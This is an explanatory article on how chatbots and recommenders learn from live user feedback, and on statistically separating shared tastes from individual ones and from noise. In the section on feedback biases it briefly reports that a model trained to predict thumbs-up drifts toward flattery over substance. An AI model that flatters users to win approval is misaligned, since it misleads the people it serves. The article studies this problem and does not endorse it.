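# Separating shared from individual preferences when models learn online from user feedback

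## How one piece of feedback mixes shared and individual preferences

Online preference learning uses feedback that arrives while a model is in use to update the model's estimate of what users want. Chatbots, coding assistants and recommender systems (software that suggests films or products) can all learn this way. This is difficult because each piece of feedback comes from one person on one occasion, but the developer hopes to learn from it about both that person's lasting tastes and everyone else's.

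Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle, gets eight paragraphs back and clicks thumbs-down. People in general may want shorter answers, or this user may want them while most others like the detail. The user may have been in a hurry and would have read the whole answer with more time, or may have clicked by accident. The system records the same click in each case, but the sensible reaction could be to shorten answers for everyone, to shorten them for this user only, or to change nothing.

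### From feedback to a reward model

Users can give many kinds of feedback besides a thumbs-down. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists ratings of a single response, choices between two responses, single-click votes, and the side-by-side tests that companies run on users of a live product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) includes behaviour among the usable signals, such as whether a user continues the conversation and whether they return the next day. Users also give feedback in words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. In the later turns, more than half of what users wrote was feedback, mostly rephrased requests, corrections and other signs that the last answer was unsatisfactory.

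The standard way to turn such signals into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe its three steps in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then train a second model, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of responses. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned version.

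The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model gives a short answer about the kettle a score of 1.5 and a long one 0.7. The formula converts the gap of 0.8 into a 69% chance that a rater picks the short answer. A gap of zero would give 50%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. A single thumbs-down doesn't compare two responses, so it needs a different training method, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Lambert points to.

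The formula doesn't include the person choosing, which Li and colleagues call the assumption of preference uniformity. The 69% could therefore mean that every user picks the short answer about seven times in ten, or that 69% of users always pick it and the other 31% never do. If each person votes once and the developer discards the names, both populations produce the same data, but in the second, short answers will reliably annoy 31% of users.

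The process described so far is offline learning, in which raters judge a fixed set of responses and developers have time to clean the data before training on it. In online learning, people using the current model supply the judgements, and the updated model then writes the responses that the next users judge. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this process at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They collect billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with Composer, their coding model, and convert users' reactions into rewards. They then adjust the model's weights, test for regressions and release the new version, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Two of the measures they track are whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. They say that the training objective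 is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress. Large batches reduce the effect of random noise, but they help less if a whole batch is skewed by who happened to be using the product, and with such a short cycle that skew can reach every user the same day.

### Four parts of a judgement

The possible causes of the thumbs-down correspond to the terms of a sum:

feedback = shared preference + individual preference + momentary state + noise

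For a star rating, the sum can be treated as the rating itself. For a click or a choice, the sum represents the user's underlying judgement, which a formula such as Bradley–Terry converts into a probability.

The shared preference is the part of what users want that holds across the population. The developer has to choose whether that means the average over all users or only what different groups agree on. The individual preference is one user's lasting departure from the shared preference. Momentary state is anything temporary about the user when they gave the feedback, such as being in a hurry or a bad mood. Noise is the remainder, which carries no information about what the user wanted, even at that moment.

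*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) applies nearly this sum to more than 100 million Netflix film ratings. In its example, the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, rates films 0.3 lower than most people do, so the prediction for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The first two numbers are shared and the last is Joe's. (Joe's severity is a rating habit more than a taste; the full model has another term for how well a film's character suits a given viewer.) Koren then added a separate adjustment for each user on each day, because the ratings one person gives in a day tend to bunch around a single value. Mood could explain that, or the influence of one rating on the next, or a different member of the household using the account. Without the adjustment, these temporary effects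 would distort the estimate of what the user is usually like. Adding it cut the typical prediction error from 0.973 to 0.961 stars, a bigger gain than any other time effect in the comparison.

Measuring the size of the four parts requires asking the same people about the same things more than once. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces, then rated them all again a week later. For the half of the women told to follow their own taste, the variation in ratings split up as follows.

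| Source of variation | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| This person's response to this item (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| How generous the person is overall | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| The session | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The tiny figure for the session is a little misleading because it includes only shifts that affected a whole sitting or everyone's ratings of one item. If someone liked one painting more for an afternoon, that was counted as error, because a single rating per item per session can't distinguish a temporary preference from a rating mistake. The mix also depends on the subject. Individual taste outweighs shared taste by about three to one for abstract paintings, but shared taste outweighs individual taste for faces. The mix can vary within one subject too. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*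 (2026) reports that some pairs of screen designs split users almost evenly while others drew a nearly unanimous choice, so no single ratio of shared to individual preference will fit everything users ask a chatbot.

People's judgements of chatbot responses seem at least as inconsistent as their judgements of paintings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), whereas guessing would have matched their earlier choice at most half the time. The figure was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. The sample is small, but slight preferences that are repeated only a little more often than chance are weak evidence of a person's tastes.

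*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 such reversals, in which one person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In the clearest case, someone rated a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper attributes this and 24 other cases to non-attitudes, where the rater had no view and gave a number because the form required one. The variation in those scores is noise. The paper classifies another 14 cases as constructed preferences, which raters made up on the spot from whatever came to mind. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These cases are closer to momentary state, since each score meant something to the rater at the time.

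Averaging over many users removes moods and slips only if they point in different directions, and some do not. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, reports that users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and click it once they have a concrete answer. They also click it at the end of a conversation, when they and the model exchange thanks and good wishes. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore comes to favour long answers over questions, and flattery over substance, even if no user prefers either. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the noise itself was biased. The less consistent raters judged content less harmful on average, and leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Influences like these affect most users the same way, so in the data they look just like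 a shared preference.

Written feedback is easier to separate into shared and individual preferences because it often includes the user's reason. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That preference is worth remembering for this user but useless for training the general model. They had a language model classify complaints from real conversations by whether each would apply to all future users with the same question, and it classified 47.9% as applying to all. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. So about half of users' written complaints may be specific to the person who made them. This method can't classify a thumbs-down, because it contains no text.

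### Two errors that pull against each other

A system that learns online can mistake one user's quirk for a preference everyone shares, or treat a real change in what everyone wants as many separate quirks.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes something close to the first error. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward OpenAI used to train it happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As mentions of the creatures increased under the Nerdy setting during training, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. The cause was a training reward, not user feedback, so the episode is only an analogy. But it shows that a style rewarded in one part of a product can spread to the rest, and a reward built from a few users' clicks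 would act on the same shared weights.

The second error, which is harder to notice, is treating a shared preference as an individual one. Suppose people start reading a chatbot's answers on their phones and come to want shorter ones. As each user complains, the system records brevity as that user's own preference. The users who complained then get shorter answers, but everyone else, including new users, still gets long ones.

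Feedback can also change suddenly without any change in taste. Netflix's average rating jumped in early 2004, from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Among other explanations, Koren hypothesizes that Netflix may have been matching subscribers with films that suited them better, or may have changed the labels on the stars.

Making a system learn less from each complaint protects the shared estimate from unusual users, but also slows its response when everyone's preferences change. Suppose that each complaint reveals how many words shorter a user wants the answer to be, and that the system moves its shared estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap. If the fraction is 20%, one unusual user who wants answers 100 words shorter takes 20 words off everyone's. If it is 1%, that user takes off one word, which nobody will notice. Now suppose that all users have come to want answers 100 words shorter. Ten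 complaints from ten different people close 89 words of the gap at 20% but only about 10 at 1%, where it takes some 220 complaints to close 89. The best fraction depends on how much users differ and how noisy their feedback is. Keeping track of who complained eases the tradeoff, because ten complaints from ten people are much stronger evidence of a shared change than ten from one person.

Pooling everyone's feedback into one estimate, without separating shared from individual preferences, works where people agree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that if all users want the same thing, a model that can tell users apart gains nothing from this and may need more examples to do as well. Where people disagree, pooling amounts to a majority vote. In the paper's example, 51% of users prefer one response to a question and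 49% prefer the other. Always giving the first response leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while giving each response in proportion to its support leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

Modelling each user separately fails because there is too little data per user. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks on about 0.6% of turns in Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. The average user produced around 97 turns, so the average was less than one click per user. That click might be a mistake, and a model built on it alone would have to learn from scratch what other users' feedback had already shown.

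Most of the work in this field therefore keeps both parts. Li and colleagues represent each user as a component common to everyone plus a personal offset, and a new user gets only the common component. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) starts each newcomer from a population prior, a distribution of preferences learned from earlier users, and updates it after every choice. The prior helps to select what the newcomer is asked only while it predicts earlier users' choices better than a learner that treats each user alone. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights in a reward model into a population term and a user deviation. The method recovered individual differences planted in artificial data, but on two datasets of real people's preferences, adding the fitted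 deviations did not reliably improve prediction over the population term alone.

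## Calculating how far one user's feedback should move each estimate

A system that estimates both what everyone wants and how each user differs has to decide how much each new rating should change each estimate. Economists faced the same problem with prices instead of ratings. In *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), Robert Lucas imagined producers in many scattered markets, which Edmund Phelps had earlier pictured as islands. Each producer immediately sees the price of their own good, but not the general price level. Suppose a baker's bread sells for 3% more than expected. Baking more is profitable if only bread has gone up, but if all prices have gone up, the extra money buys nothing extra and the baker should bake the same amount as before. The baker can't tell which has happened from the price of bread alone.

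Lucas's producers know from experience how much the general price level tends to depart from forecasts and how much individual prices tend to depart from the general level, and they split the surprise accordingly. *Aggregate Supply with Imperfect Information* (Parker, 2019) gives an example in which local changes cause two thirds of the variation in a producer's price. Two thirds of any surprise should then count as local, so the baker would guess that bread has risen 2% relative to other goods and that prices in general have risen 1%.

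For a chatbot, the shared preference corresponds to the general price level and the individual preference to the local part. Feedback also contains noise, so the calculation must assign a share to that too.

### Splitting a single rating

Suppose a chatbot asks users to rate its short answers out of five stars. The developer expects a new user to give 3.5, but the user gives 4.5. The one-star difference may come from the shared preference, this user's individual preference, or noise, which here includes the user's momentary state.

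How likely each cause is depends on its variance, the average squared distance from what the developer expected. In this example, the variance is 0.04 for uncertainty about the shared value, 0.25 for lasting differences between individuals, and 1 for noise. The typical sizes of the three effects are the square roots of these variances, or 0.2, 0.5 and 1 star.

Now let the shared estimate move by some fraction *k* of the surprise. A large *k* corrects more of any real error in the shared estimate, but it also brings in more of the user's own taste and more noise. If the three causes are independent, the expected squared error after the update is

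(1 − k)² × 0.04 + k² × (0.25 + 1)

This is smallest when k = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25 + 1), which is 3%. The same calculation for the individual estimate gives 0.25 / 1.29, or 19%. The general rule is

fraction of the surprise due to a cause = variance of that cause / sum of all the variances

The remaining 78% of the surprise is probably noise and should move neither estimate. After the update, the developer predicts 3.53 stars from everyone else and about 3.72 from this user.

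*Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) explains that a rule of this kind has the smallest average squared error of any linear rule, whatever the shapes of the distributions. If the distributions are normal, no nonlinear rule does better either.

Each new rating shrinks the 0.04, which measures the developer's uncertainty, but not the 0.25, which measures how much people really differ. A developer who started with no idea would reach an uncertainty of about 0.04 after one rating from each of 31 people.

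### A hundred ratings from one person, or one from each of a hundred people

If the general price level rises, every producer in Lucas's model mistakes part of the increase for a local one and produces more. The producers can't see what is happening in other markets, but a chatbot's developer receives feedback from all users and can average it to separate shared preferences from individual ones.

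| Feedback | Due to the shared value | Due to individual differences | Due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 3% | 19% | 78% |
| Mean of 100 ratings from one user | 13% | 83% | 3% |
| Mean of one rating from each of 100 users | 76% | 5% | 19% |

When one user gives 100 ratings on separate occasions, the variance of the noise in their mean falls from 1 to 0.01. The user's own taste is the same in every rating, so its variance stays at 0.25, and the shared value gets 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01) = 13% of the surprise. Even a million ratings from this user would raise that only to 14%, which is what the developer would get from five people giving one rating each. If 100 people give one rating each, their differences average out along with the noise, and the calculation becomes 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.01) = 76%. (All 100 ratings from one user might also come from a single bad-tempered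 afternoon, in which case the mood wouldn't average out either.)

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on individual annotators when there are too few of them. Three annotators judged the emojis that various language models had chosen to go with sentences. Differences in how severely the annotators scored overall explained 22.1% of the variation in scores, while differences between the models, which the benchmark was meant to measure, explained 0.7%. With all three annotators included, Gemma-3-27B ranked first. Leaving out one annotator put Claude-3-Haiku first, and leaving out another put that model last. The paper's reliability formula divides the variation due to annotators' preferences for particular models only by the number of annotators, so adding more sentences would not have reduced it.

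The 100 ratings provide much less information about each person's taste than about the shared value. Even after the other 99 ratings have given a precise estimate of the shared value, a person's single rating moves the estimate of their own taste by only about 20% of the difference between that rating and the shared estimate.

### Shrinkage follows from the same rule

When many users have contributed, the shared value is almost certain and its variance drops out of the sum. For a user with *n* ratings, the rule becomes

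weight on the user's own average = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/n)

The user's own ratings get 20% of the weight after one rating, 50% after four and 96% after a hundred, and the population average gets the rest. Shrinkage, the pull toward that average, is therefore stronger for users with few ratings.

Statisticians have derived the formula in several ways. *metboost* (2017) gives it for mixed-effects models, which fit one average for everybody plus an adjustment for each group of observations (here, each user's ratings). *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) shows that the mixed-effects approach and a Bayesian calculation give the same answer if the variances are known.

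The James–Stein estimator, published in 1961, provides a stronger reason for shrinkage. When estimating three or more averages at once, it pulls them all towards a common point, which gives a smaller expected total squared error than leaving each unadjusted, whatever the true averages are. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain the result through empirical Bayes, which means estimating the prior distribution from the same data it will help interpret.

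They tested it on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times at the start of the 1970 season, using those results to predict the rest of the season. The players' early averages varied only slightly more than they would have by luck alone, so most of the differences were probably luck, and the formula gave each player's own average a weight of just 21%. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players.

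Efron and Morris also applied the method where some averages were much noisier than others. In a survey of toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador, the city with the highest measured rate was 29% above what its age distribution implied, but this figure was so uncertain that shrinkage cut it to 3.5%. The second-highest city's figure was much more precise, so it fell only from 21% to 19%, which made it the highest. A list of a chatbot's most unusual users would need the same treatment, since many of those at the top would have rated only a few answers.

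*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied shrinkage to 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset in which participants from many countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For each person, Raj fitted a line that converted a shared reward model's scores into that person's ratings, to allow for people who rate generously or use only part of the scale. Compared with a single line for everyone, separate lines cut the typical prediction error by 7.0%, and shrinking them towards the population's line cut it by 8.6%. Shrinkage helped more when people had given few ratings. Unshrunk lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the population line, whereas shrunk lines did better than it from five ratings onwards.

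With around three ratings per person, however, the shrunk lines did worse than the population line. This shouldn't happen on average if the variances and the model are right, so one or the other was probably wrong for people with so little data. Predictions also got worse for 28% of people overall. The method didn't improve predictions of which response someone would prefer. The reward model ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly both before and after the adjustment, because raising or stretching all of a person's scores doesn't change their order.

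### Estimating the variances

A developer can estimate the three variances from repeated ratings, like those that Leder and colleagues collected for paintings and faces.

Suppose many users rate short answers on two separate occasions. Lasting taste can't explain the difference between a user's two ratings, so the difference must be noise. If the squared difference averages 2, each rating has a noise variance of 1. The developer then takes each user's mean and finds that these means have a variance of 0.75 across users. Averaging two ratings halves the noise variance to 0.5, which leaves 0.25 for lasting differences between people. The developer can calculate the uncertainty about the shared value from the noise variance, the variance in lasting taste, and the number of people who have already given feedback.

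The subtraction gives a negative number when users' means happen to vary less than the noise alone would predict. Raj, like many statisticians, then sets the variance to zero, so every user gets the population estimate. Raj also checked the subtraction method against a full mixed-effects model. The two methods' estimates of how much people varied differed by 3.5% for slopes and 11.1% for offsets. *Efficient moment calculations for variance components* (2016) extends the method to large datasets in which each user rates a different handful of items, as in real products.

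*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) makes such an estimate from survey answers. About 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Of the variation in how far people departed from the average answer, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. Only 6.4 points of the stable part came from a general tendency to answer high or low, and the other 54.8 were specific to the person and the question. The answers were not judgements of chatbots, but the painting ratings followed the same pattern. A single number per user would therefore miss most of the stable differences between users. The 0.25 in the worked example applies only to short answers, and preferences for jokes or bullet points would need their own variances.

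The number of people limits how precisely differences between them can be measured. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows the equivalent limit for language models producing simulated ratings. With only three models, the estimated variance in their severity was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for run-to-run noise, which was measured thousands of times, was only 0.104 to 0.112. A developer with three very active testers would likewise have a precise estimate of the noise but a very imprecise estimate of how much tastes vary.

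Repeating a question also can't reveal a consistent misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, and the calculation will count their disagreement over the word's meaning as a difference in taste.

### From ratings to choices between two responses

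Choices are harder to average than stars, but the rule still works approximately if the developer treats each choice as a very noisy measurement of the gap between two responses' scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of that noise is about

1 / (p × (1 − p))

where *p* is the predicted probability of the choice. For an evenly balanced pair it is 4, and for a pair where the model is already 90% sure it is 11.

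For an evenly balanced pair, with the same variances of 0.04 and 0.25 now measured in units of score, one choice of the short answer moves the shared estimate by 0.04 / 4.29, or 0.9%, of the surprise and the individual estimate by 5.8%. The predicted probability that this user will pick the short answer next time rises from 50% to about 53%, while for everyone else it rises to 50.5%. The approximation becomes less accurate as the predicted probability nears 0 or 1, because one unexpected choice there implies a very large surprise.

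Repeated choices can be used to estimate the noise, as repeated ratings can. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices 68% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, each choice would match the person's usual preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). For preferences that people had called slight, each choice would match about 71% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped slight preferences from its tests because people repeated them so inconsistently. For learning, the weighting rule suggests keeping them but giving them less weight.

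*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses Bayesian updating to estimate from each user's choices how much weight they put on different qualities, starting from a prior shared by all users. In simulations that matched its assumptions, its 90% intervals were about as reliable as they should be, containing the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. But the intervals had hardly narrowed, so 25 choices were still too few to say much about one person.

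Real data may fit the assumptions less well. Raj used the shrinkage formula to forecast how much shrinkage would help on each of several datasets. On four datasets of numerical ratings, the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual improvement. On MultiPref, which records preferences in ordered categories, Raj forecast an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%.

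### When the assumptions fail

The calculation for 100 users assumed that their tastes were independent. Suppose instead that most of them are programmers with similar tastes, so that any two users' deviations have a correlation of 0.1. Their mean should then move the shared estimate by 52% of the surprise instead of 76%. The 100 accounts provide as much information about the shared preference as about 34 independent users would, and adding more accounts from the same group could never raise that number above 50. If one person controls all 100 accounts, their mean should move the shared estimate by only 13% of the surprise.

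Shrinkage relies on a related assumption, that all users come from one population with one average. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) notes that data from online experiments often violate the equivalent assumption. Raj worries that because shrinkage acts most strongly on people with few ratings, it will pull their estimates towards a majority they don't resemble if they come mainly from under-represented groups. Sorting users by demographics may not help much. In PRISM, of six characteristics including age, education and politics, only gender was reliably linked to how people used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

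The rule also moves each estimate in proportion to the surprise, however large, which is a mistake if a few users have extreme tastes. Suppose the overall variance is still 0.25, but it is 0.1 for 95% of users and 3.1 for the other 5%, and the developer has 100 ratings from one user. If their mean is half a star from the prediction, the user is probably ordinary, and the shared estimate should move by 26% of the surprise, twice what the simple rule gives. If their mean is 2.5 stars away, the user almost certainly has extreme tastes, and the shared estimate should move by only about 1% of the surprise. The simple rule would shift everyone's estimate by a third of a star because of this one user.

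Shrinkage pulls eccentric users' own estimates too far towards the average. The baseball data included Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris chose because he was known to be exceptional. He hit .400 early in the season, shrinkage cut the prediction to .290, and he went on to hit .346. Efron and Morris therefore limited how far shrinkage could move any one player's estimate. One such limit gave a prediction of .351 for Clemente, but it made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who had started badly at .178 and finished on .316, because shrinkage could no longer raise his estimate as far. 45 attempts are too few for the formula to distinguish an exceptional player from a lucky or unlucky one. More data per person reduces the problem, and *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction* (2024) similarly finds that assuming the wrong distribution matters less when there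 is plenty of data in each group.

Small errors in the variances have little effect on accuracy. If the developer assumes that individual differences have a variance of 0.225 when the true value is 0.25, the expected squared error of the shared estimate after 100 ratings from one user rises by about 0.1%. In Raj's simulations, estimating the variances instead of knowing them raised the average error by about 0.2%.

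Large errors in the variance between users do more harm. A developer who sets it to 0.05 will move the shared estimate by 40% of this user's surprise instead of 13%. The expected squared error is then 0.056, compared with 0.04 if the developer had ignored the user. With a single rating, the same mistake hardly matters because it only raises the weight from 3.1% to 3.7%. Underestimating how much people differ is therefore most harmful with users who give the most feedback.

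### When the general level becomes more volatile

Lucas studied how the weights change when one of the variances changes. If the general price level starts to swing widely, a producer should attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond to it less, even though nothing about the producer's own market has changed.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a product redesign or a new kind of user makes the shared value much less certain, raising its variance tenfold to 0.4. One rating should then move the shared estimate by 24% of the surprise instead of 3%. For the mean of 100 ratings from one user, the shared part rises from 13% to 61%, and the individual part falls from 83% to 38%.

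Lucas looked for this effect in data from 18 countries between 1951 and 1967. If producers mistook general price rises for local ones, an increase in total spending would raise output in the same year, so he estimated how much it did. An extra 1% of spending raised output by 0.91% in the United States, where spending was fairly stable, but by only 0.01% in Argentina and 0.02% in Paraguay, the two countries where it was volatile. In the other 15 countries, the figure ranged from 0.29% to 0.82%. Lucas had predicted this pattern, but he acknowledged that with only two types of country, his sample amounted to two data points.

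Ball, Mankiw and Romer (1988) later repeated the comparison with 43 countries in *The New Keynesian Economics and the Output-Inflation Trade-off*. They argued instead that firms change their prices often when inflation is high, so extra spending raises prices before it can affect output. Countries with high inflation also tend to have volatile spending, and once they controlled for average inflation, volatility had no significant effect. Froyen and Waud, in *Demand Variability, Supply Shocks and the Output-Inflation Tradeoff*, studied three decades of change in the United States and concluded that Lucas's mechanism had not played a significant role.

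These results cast doubt on whether producers behaved as Lucas supposed, but the arithmetic still gives the best weights for anyone who knows the variances. Clerc and Dos Santos Ferreira (2022) point out in *Dispersed information and the non-neutrality of money* that Lucas's model assumes everyone learns the true general level one period later. A chatbot's developer has a harder task in this respect, because nobody ever announces the true shared preference. A developer who measured the variances while the product was stable could therefore keep moving the shared estimate by 3% per rating long after the right figure had become 24%.

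## Collecting feedback from which the two parts can be told apart

A developer can split feedback into shared and individual parts only if the data contain the right comparisons. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if an unlimited amount of a given kind of data would determine it. When a quantity isn't identifiable, collecting more of the same feedback won't determine it.

In the simplest case, a constant could belong to either part. Suppose three users rate the same short answers and average 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 stars. The developer could set the shared value at 3.6 with deviations of +0.4, 0 and −0.4, or at 3.0 with deviations of +1.0, +0.6 and +0.2. Both versions predict every rating equally well. Developers usually solve this by requiring the deviations to average zero, which makes the shared value the average across the people who gave feedback. If all three are programmers, any taste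 that programmers have and other users lack then counts as shared.

When people choose between two responses instead of rating them, their general tendency to rate harshly or leniently cancels out, but the choices leave other quantities undetermined. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every choice unchanged. Choices therefore can't show whether a chatbot's tax answers are worse than its recipes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds that if a model estimates both the average score and its spread, doubling both also leaves the choices unchanged. It proposes collecting judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this second problem by fixing the amount of noise, so it measures differences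 in taste only relative to that noise.

### Repeated choices and the option not to choose

Anonymous votes can't show whether each person chooses the short answer about the kettle 70% of the time, or 70% of people always choose it and the rest never do. In both cases, two people picked at random will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

Asking people the same question twice separates the two cases. People contradict themselves 42% of the time in the first case, as often as they disagree with each other, and never in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the gap between how often people disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves measures lasting differences between them. If people contradicted themselves 32% of the time, the gap would be 10 percentage points, and lasting differences would account for about 24%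 of the variation in choices. The proof assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first, so people who remember and repeat their first choice will seem to have firmer tastes than they do.

Repeats don't show how many people had no preference and chose at random because the form required an answer. An even split could come from people who lean neither way, from two opposed camps, or from people who don't care. Depending on the cause, a developer might average the votes, personalize, or ask a better question. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, using 512 anonymous choices per question to pick among these options was hardly better than guessing. Repeats identified the opposed camps, a "no preference" option identified the people who didn't care, and only the two together reliably distinguished all three cases.

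The simulations assume that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either option. This may be optimistic, since the inconsistent raters that Ghafouri and colleagues studied leaned in one direction.

A developer who wants only the shared average still needs to know which choices came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups, whose scores for summaries are as follows.

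| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score but wins slightly more than half the time against either of the others, because two of the three groups prefer it in each comparison. Anonymous votes don't show that the third group's preference is much stronger. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average score from anonymous choices. Pairing each judgement with one more from the same user is enough for an approximate correction.

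### When users rate only their own conversations

Suppose Ana rates only recipes and gives them 4.5 stars on average, while Ben rates only tax answers and gives them 3.5. Ana may be generous, or the recipes may be better than the tax answers. The developer can add a constant to Ana's deviation and subtract it from the quality of the recipes without changing any prediction, and the same is true of Ben and the tax answers. If Carla rates both kinds of answer and gives each 4.0, they are probably about equally good, which makes Ana generous and Ben severe. A chain of such overlaps can make users comparable even if they have never rated the same thing.

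Overlap matters even more when tastes differ by subject. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask a chatbot about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. If nobody else asks such questions, the developer can't tell whether experts like jargon or whether everyone would like it in answers to those questions.

They tested this using HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two groups had also written different kinds of prompt. They added artificial labels for what each group would have said about the other's prompts, then trained reward models with varying amounts of overlap between the two groups' prompts. With no overlap, the models predicted well on familiar combinations of labeller and prompt, but accuracy fell below 55% when the combinations were swapped. Accuracy on swapped combinations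 rose with the overlap. A model trained to ignore the type of prompt did better when there was some overlap, but also failed when there was none.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly assigning prompts and responses to a representative group of people as the gold standard. But people may judge answers to someone else's question by different criteria than answers to their own. A practical compromise is to let people ask their own questions most of the time and occasionally show them a shared one.

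### Spending 1,000 judgements

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 ratings of short answers. As before, lasting differences between people have a variance of 0.25 and noise has a variance of 1. If every user gives the same number of ratings, then

variance of the shared estimate = 0.25 / number of users + 1 / number of ratings

The reliability of a user's estimated deviation is the share of the variation in users' averages that comes from lasting taste. It equals the weight the shrinkage rule puts on a user's own ratings.

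| Design | Variance of shared estimate | Reliability of each user's deviation | Typical error in the estimate of the 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 users, 100 ratings each | 0.026 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 100 users, 10 ratings each | 0.0035 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 500 users, 2 ratings each | 0.0015 | 0.33 | 23% |
| 1,000 users, 1 rating each | 0.00125 | 0.20 | No estimate possible |

With ten users, the developer learns each person's taste almost exactly, but the shared estimate is typically wrong by 0.16 stars. With 500 users, that error falls to 0.04 stars, but two ratings reveal little about any one person. Going from 500 users to 1,000 hardly improves the shared estimate and makes it impossible to separate taste from noise, because nobody has rated twice. A second rating from each person therefore costs little and provides a lot of information. (The last column assumes normal distributions.)

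Recruiting people also costs money. If adding a user costs as much as *c* extra ratings, the estimate of shared preferences is most precise for a given budget when each user gives √(*c* × 1 / 0.25) ratings. For example, if training each recruit costs as much as 25 ratings, ten ratings per user is best.

Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, derive a similar result for reward models that can distinguish between users. Their bound limits how far a model's average error on its training data can differ from its average error over the whole population:

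difference ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (W/n + B))]

Here *m* is the number of raters and *n* is the number of examples each one judges. *W* is how much the error varies, on average, across one rater's examples, and *B* is how much the average error varies between raters. The term *g* depends only on how certain the developer wants to be. More examples per rater shrink the contribution of *W* but not of *B*, so the bound never reaches zero with a fixed number of raters. With more raters, the bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

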